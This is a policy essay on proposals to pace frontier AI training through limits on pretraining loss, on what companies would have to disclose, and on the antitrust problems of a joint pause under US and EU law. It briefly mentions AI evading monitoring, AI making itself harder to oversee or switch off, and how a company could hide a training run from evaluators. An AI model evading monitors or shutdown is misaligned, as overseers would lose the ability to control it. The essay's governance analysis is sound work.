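The first objection is that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

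Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains Zs, so it could stay within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing or letting each company argue in its own words that its model is safe.

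Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also raised the concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit was lifted.

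The companies' loss figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 100. Company A splits the passage into 100 tokens and reports a loss of 1.00 per token, while company B splits it into 140 and reports 0.71. A limit of 0.75 would stop company B but not company A.

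Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that part of the problem. But both companies would also have to use the same text, and it could not be in either model's training data. OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which it is unlikely to want to share with Anthropic. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and run the test for everyone.

Computing power is the most familiar alternative, but it has become a worse guide to capability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods have contributed more to capability than larger training runs. A cap on computing power that looked strict two years ago might not have slowed the development of these models at all.

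### What members would have to reveal

Kaplan wants to track the loss along with what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. An evaluator could check all of these, but a competitor would learn something valuable from each.

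| Measure | What an evaluator needs | What a competitor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining loss** | Each new model's score on text it has not seen | How good the next models are, months before release |
| **Capability after training** | Test results for the finished model | What the next product can do |
| **Evading monitoring** | Attempts to get past the company's monitors | Where its detection is weak |
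| **AI's share of AI research** | Staff interviews, code and records of experiments | How fast it can improve, and by what methods |
| **Computing power** | Records of every large job | Its costs, and how much it spends on new models |

Records of computing power also have to be nearly complete. A company might have chips that can do 100 units of work a month and want to hide a banned training run that needs 30. If evaluators can account for only 90 units a month, the company can use the other 10 to finish the run in three months. If they can account for 98, the run takes 15 months. But if the company's researchers find a method that needs half the computing power, it takes seven and a half. Evaluators therefore have to account for more of the computing power as training methods improve, or hidden runs will take less time.

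Companies are still uneasy about disclosing such things, even to the public's representatives. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, measuring how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, since a slowdown would defeat its own purpose if it revealed the leader's methods to everyone.

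What a company keeps secret also seems to depend on what its rivals disclose. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and wrote that he was responding in kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one observer who strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report already contained such figures for Anthropic. If so, Anthropic published in December what it had kept secret in November, mainly because a competitor had published first. This fits Askell and colleagues' view that companies tend to answer a show of trust with one of their own.

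Embedded evaluators could check whether a company had kept to a limit and publish only the result. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic plans to bring in people from several organisations, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams, and he says it has begun working with them. A joint slowdown would require evaluators at the other member companies too. An evaluator who worked at two of the companies would know both release schedules and could become the kind of go-between that antitrust law forbids.

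### Why a joint delay resembles a cartel

Suppose three developers sign an agreement not to release any model above a certain capability score for six months. An American court would first ask whether competitors had made an agreement, and the signed document would prove that they had. It would then look at the terms, which restrict output by keeping better products off the market.

Courts ordinarily treat such restrictions as per se violations. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said they do so because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The Court made an exception in that case, which concerned television rights to college football, because a football league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers can't easily use this argument, since each can sell a model without the others. They would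 have to persuade the judge that a safety pause is too new and unusual to be condemned automatically.

If they succeeded, the court would apply the rule of reason, and the companies would want to argue that the pause had prevented a catastrophe. *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) makes this difficult. The engineers lost with the same argument the companies would make, that competition leads to careless work. The Supreme Court didn't dispute that bad engineering is dangerous, but it held that a court may weigh only an agreement's effects on competition and may not accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous.

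Companies can still argue that an agreement helps the market work. Buyers who can't judge a model's safety may buy with more confidence if every developer runs the same tests. This is a decent defence of a testing standard, but a much weaker one of a six-month pause, which gives buyers nothing new to choose from while it lasts.

The threat of triple damages is worst for small companies. In an American conspiracy case, each defendant can be liable for the whole amount, so a small developer could have to pay damages based on a large developer's sales.

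The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how companies organise it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others are told, so that they can pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger. The antitrust risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, and high if the companies sign a contract with each other. As a middle option, each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

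### Acting alone or on a government's orders

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so OpenAI could pause on its own in September without risk under that section. It could also publish its own limit on loss and keep to it. Kaplan describes the proposal roughly this way, as something companies could "individually" use. Pachocki's text sounds more collective because it refers to common limits and an "industry standard". A court would look at what the companies did rather than how they described it. If they met, discussed a number and then each announced the same one, a judge or jury could infer that they had agreed on it.

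Public statements can carry antitrust risk too. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, because its executives had told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival had not accepted. Anthropic's statement that it would pause if others did has a similar form. The similarity probably goes no further, because Anthropic was discussing a danger to the public and asking for a public process, but it is a reason for a lawyer to review such an essay before publication.

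A legal order would remove most of the antitrust risk. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain capability threshold, complying would clearly not be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but thinks it is the least likely in the near term. Informal encouragement from officials gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. Companies that agreed on a slowdown at a meeting with the president's AI task force might have no immunity either.

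### The lawful routes are slow

Companies can already seek reassurance in advance by requesting a business review letter from the Department of Justice or an advisory opinion from the FTC. Both procedures often take months, according to Just Security's article, and customers can still sue because neither the letter nor the opinion binds them.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research, development or production under the rule of reason. If the companies notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, it also limits private plaintiffs to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act suits a jointly built testing laboratory but is a poor fit for engineers who need to call a competitor the same day about a flaw, because they have no formal venture to report to the agencies. It also doesn't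 cover a promise to stop producing something.

Congress extended similar protection to standard-setting bodies in 2004. A standards body could publish a common way to measure pretraining loss and let each company decide what to do with the result. But the extension does not cover the companies that sit on the body's committees, so they would still be exposed to antitrust liability if they used the meetings to agree on a release date.

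Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That's probably right for tests, research and warnings. It's less convincing for a joint delay, which needs protection from private lawsuits more than it needs a favorable letter from an agency.

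General guidance would take companies less time than separate applications. The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors gave companies some idea of what was allowed, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and nothing has replaced them. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others have used the agencies' public consultation to ask for guidance on AI. In April 2026 the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Felstead would like the agencies to explain in new guidelines when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. By the summer, however, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security.

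### European competition law

A slowdown among the leading developers would also affect customers in Europe, so an American exemption wouldn't be enough. Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, specifically covers those that limit production or technical development. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Irish beef processors who had agreed to reduce their capacity, even though the industry had far too much. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

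An exception covers agreements that promote technical or economic progress. The companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission applied this exception to washing machine makers that had agreed to stop selling their least efficient models, and counted the reduction in pollution as a benefit. AI companies could similarly argue that a less dangerous product benefits everybody. But the washing machine makers kept developing better machines, whereas a pause would hold back the AI companies' best products.

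### The bill that would allow joint delays

In June 2026 Robert Latta, a House Republican, tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI security to the annual defence bill through his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Five weeks later he and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a revised version as a separate bill. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the same measure in the Senate, but it has not become law.

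The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks, all of which concern what an AI system could do or what somebody could do with it:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
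- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI makes it much harder for people to oversee it, contain it or switch it off.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, so that one of the dangers above becomes substantially more likely.
- Somebody gets unauthorised access to an AI system and creates one of these dangers, or does so on behalf of one of the four countries.

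Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks if they acted in good faith and only for security. "Assistance" includes staff, software and data. A company that received any of it would need internal controls to stop its people from using it for any other purpose.

Under the bill, developers could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they wouldn't need permission. The bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a delay, and it keeps the notice secret. In principle, three developers could notify the department and start a one-year slowdown the same day, without ever telling their customers why the next model was late.

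If anyone sued, the companies would have the burden of proving, as more likely than not, that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. This could be hard, because a developer that is three months behind its rivals gains three months to catch up if everybody else stops. If one of its executives has mentioned this in an email, a plaintiff's lawyer will use the email as evidence.

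Latta's amendment would have given the government more power to step in.

| | Amendment, June 2026 | Bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it protects in a delay** | Exchanging information or help in order to coordinate one | Coordinating or agreeing on one |
| **Who gets notice** | The Attorney General and the FTC | The Justice Department's antitrust chief |
| **When the government can stop sincere companies** | It decides that they are unreasonably harming competition | It shows that they are likely to increase the covered risks overall |

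Under the July version, a good-faith delay that reduced one of the six risks could stay exempt even if it greatly harmed customers. The department could get an injunction if the companies failed to prove their good faith, or if the department showed that the delay increased the danger. It might argue, for example, that the delay was letting a less careful developer take the lead. It could support that argument with Anthropic's own essay, in which the company warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

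The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) describes the exemption as narrow and says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market division, monopolisation and boycotts. The bill's text excludes those practices from the protection for exchanging information, but doesn't repeat the exclusion for delays. A price-fixing agreement disguised as a delay should still fall outside the exemption, because its purpose wouldn't be security. The omission may matter more for boycotts. If all the leading developers agreed to give a new model only to trusted customers, everyone else could call that a boycott, but it is one of the arrangements the bill's supporters want to allow.

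The bill's provisions on sharing information closely follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Just Security's article argues that the 2015 law may have done more to make lawyers confident about what was legal than to change it. The law came 20 months after the agencies' reassurance of April 2014, which had failed to convince lawyers. Like the 2015 law, the bill applies to state as well as federal antitrust law, which agency guidance can't do.

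The 2015 law did not protect companies that agreed to keep products off the market, so the new bill's supporters can cite it as a good precedent for only half of the bill. The other half would permit conduct much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

### The dispute over an exemption

In their Just Security article, Schnabel and Crane say Congress needs to act quickly. They think guidance from the agencies would help but couldn't stop private lawsuits, and that researchers who find a dangerous flaw can't wait for a lawyer to study the facts. As a modest example of a useful delay, they describe several developers who want to let the government examine their models for 90 days before release instead of 30. Each might fear losing customers by doing this alone, and an agreement would remove that fear. Schnabel and Crane helped shape the bill through the Law Reform Institute, where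 Schnabel is president, so they are advocates for it as well as experts on it.

Google, safety groups and conservative think tanks also support the bill. Even a sceptic might accept the campaign group Encode AI's argument that once companies can legally coordinate on threats, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Supporters in the sponsors' announcement talk mostly about Chinese espionage and sharing information. Hardly any mention delays, so it is hard to tell how many would defend that part of the bill.

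Felstead wants clearer protection for safety work without giving up antitrust law's basic principles. He accepts that legal uncertainty discourages companies, and that a coordinated pause might be the most valuable thing they could do together. But he doesn't want a general exemption, because the industry is already concentrated and a badly drafted one could cover ordinary collusion.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggest ways to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The FTC chairman has also been sceptical. At a panel on the question held by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most panellists preferred guidance to an exemption.

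OpenAI, which proposed common limits, has said that it doesn't need a waiver. This weakens the claim that antitrust law is preventing a slowdown, at least in OpenAI's case. OpenAI may intend each developer to adopt the limits separately, or it may expect the government to impose them. Either would avoid most of the legal problem. But a company can easily drop a separate promise when a competitor doesn't make one, as the conditional clauses in the companies' safety frameworks show.

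As the bill stands, the sceptics have the stronger argument on delays. Its supporters rely on the burden of proof to prevent abuse, but nobody can challenge an agreement they don't know about, and the notice is secret. Customers and smaller developers would have no say in a restriction that affected them. Congress could require the companies to publish the length of the delay and the reason for it, with only the dangerous details removed, and make the exemption expire after a few months unless the department renewed it. It could also require outside verification, which the bill doesn't mention, even though Anthropic made it a condition of pausing.

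The case for protecting warnings is much stronger than the case for protecting agreed delays, and AI could advance a long way while Congress waits. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. If that continued for 20 months, the time between the 2014 guidance and the 2015 law, AI could handle tasks 32 times as long. Congress could protect information sharing first and take longer to decide about delays.
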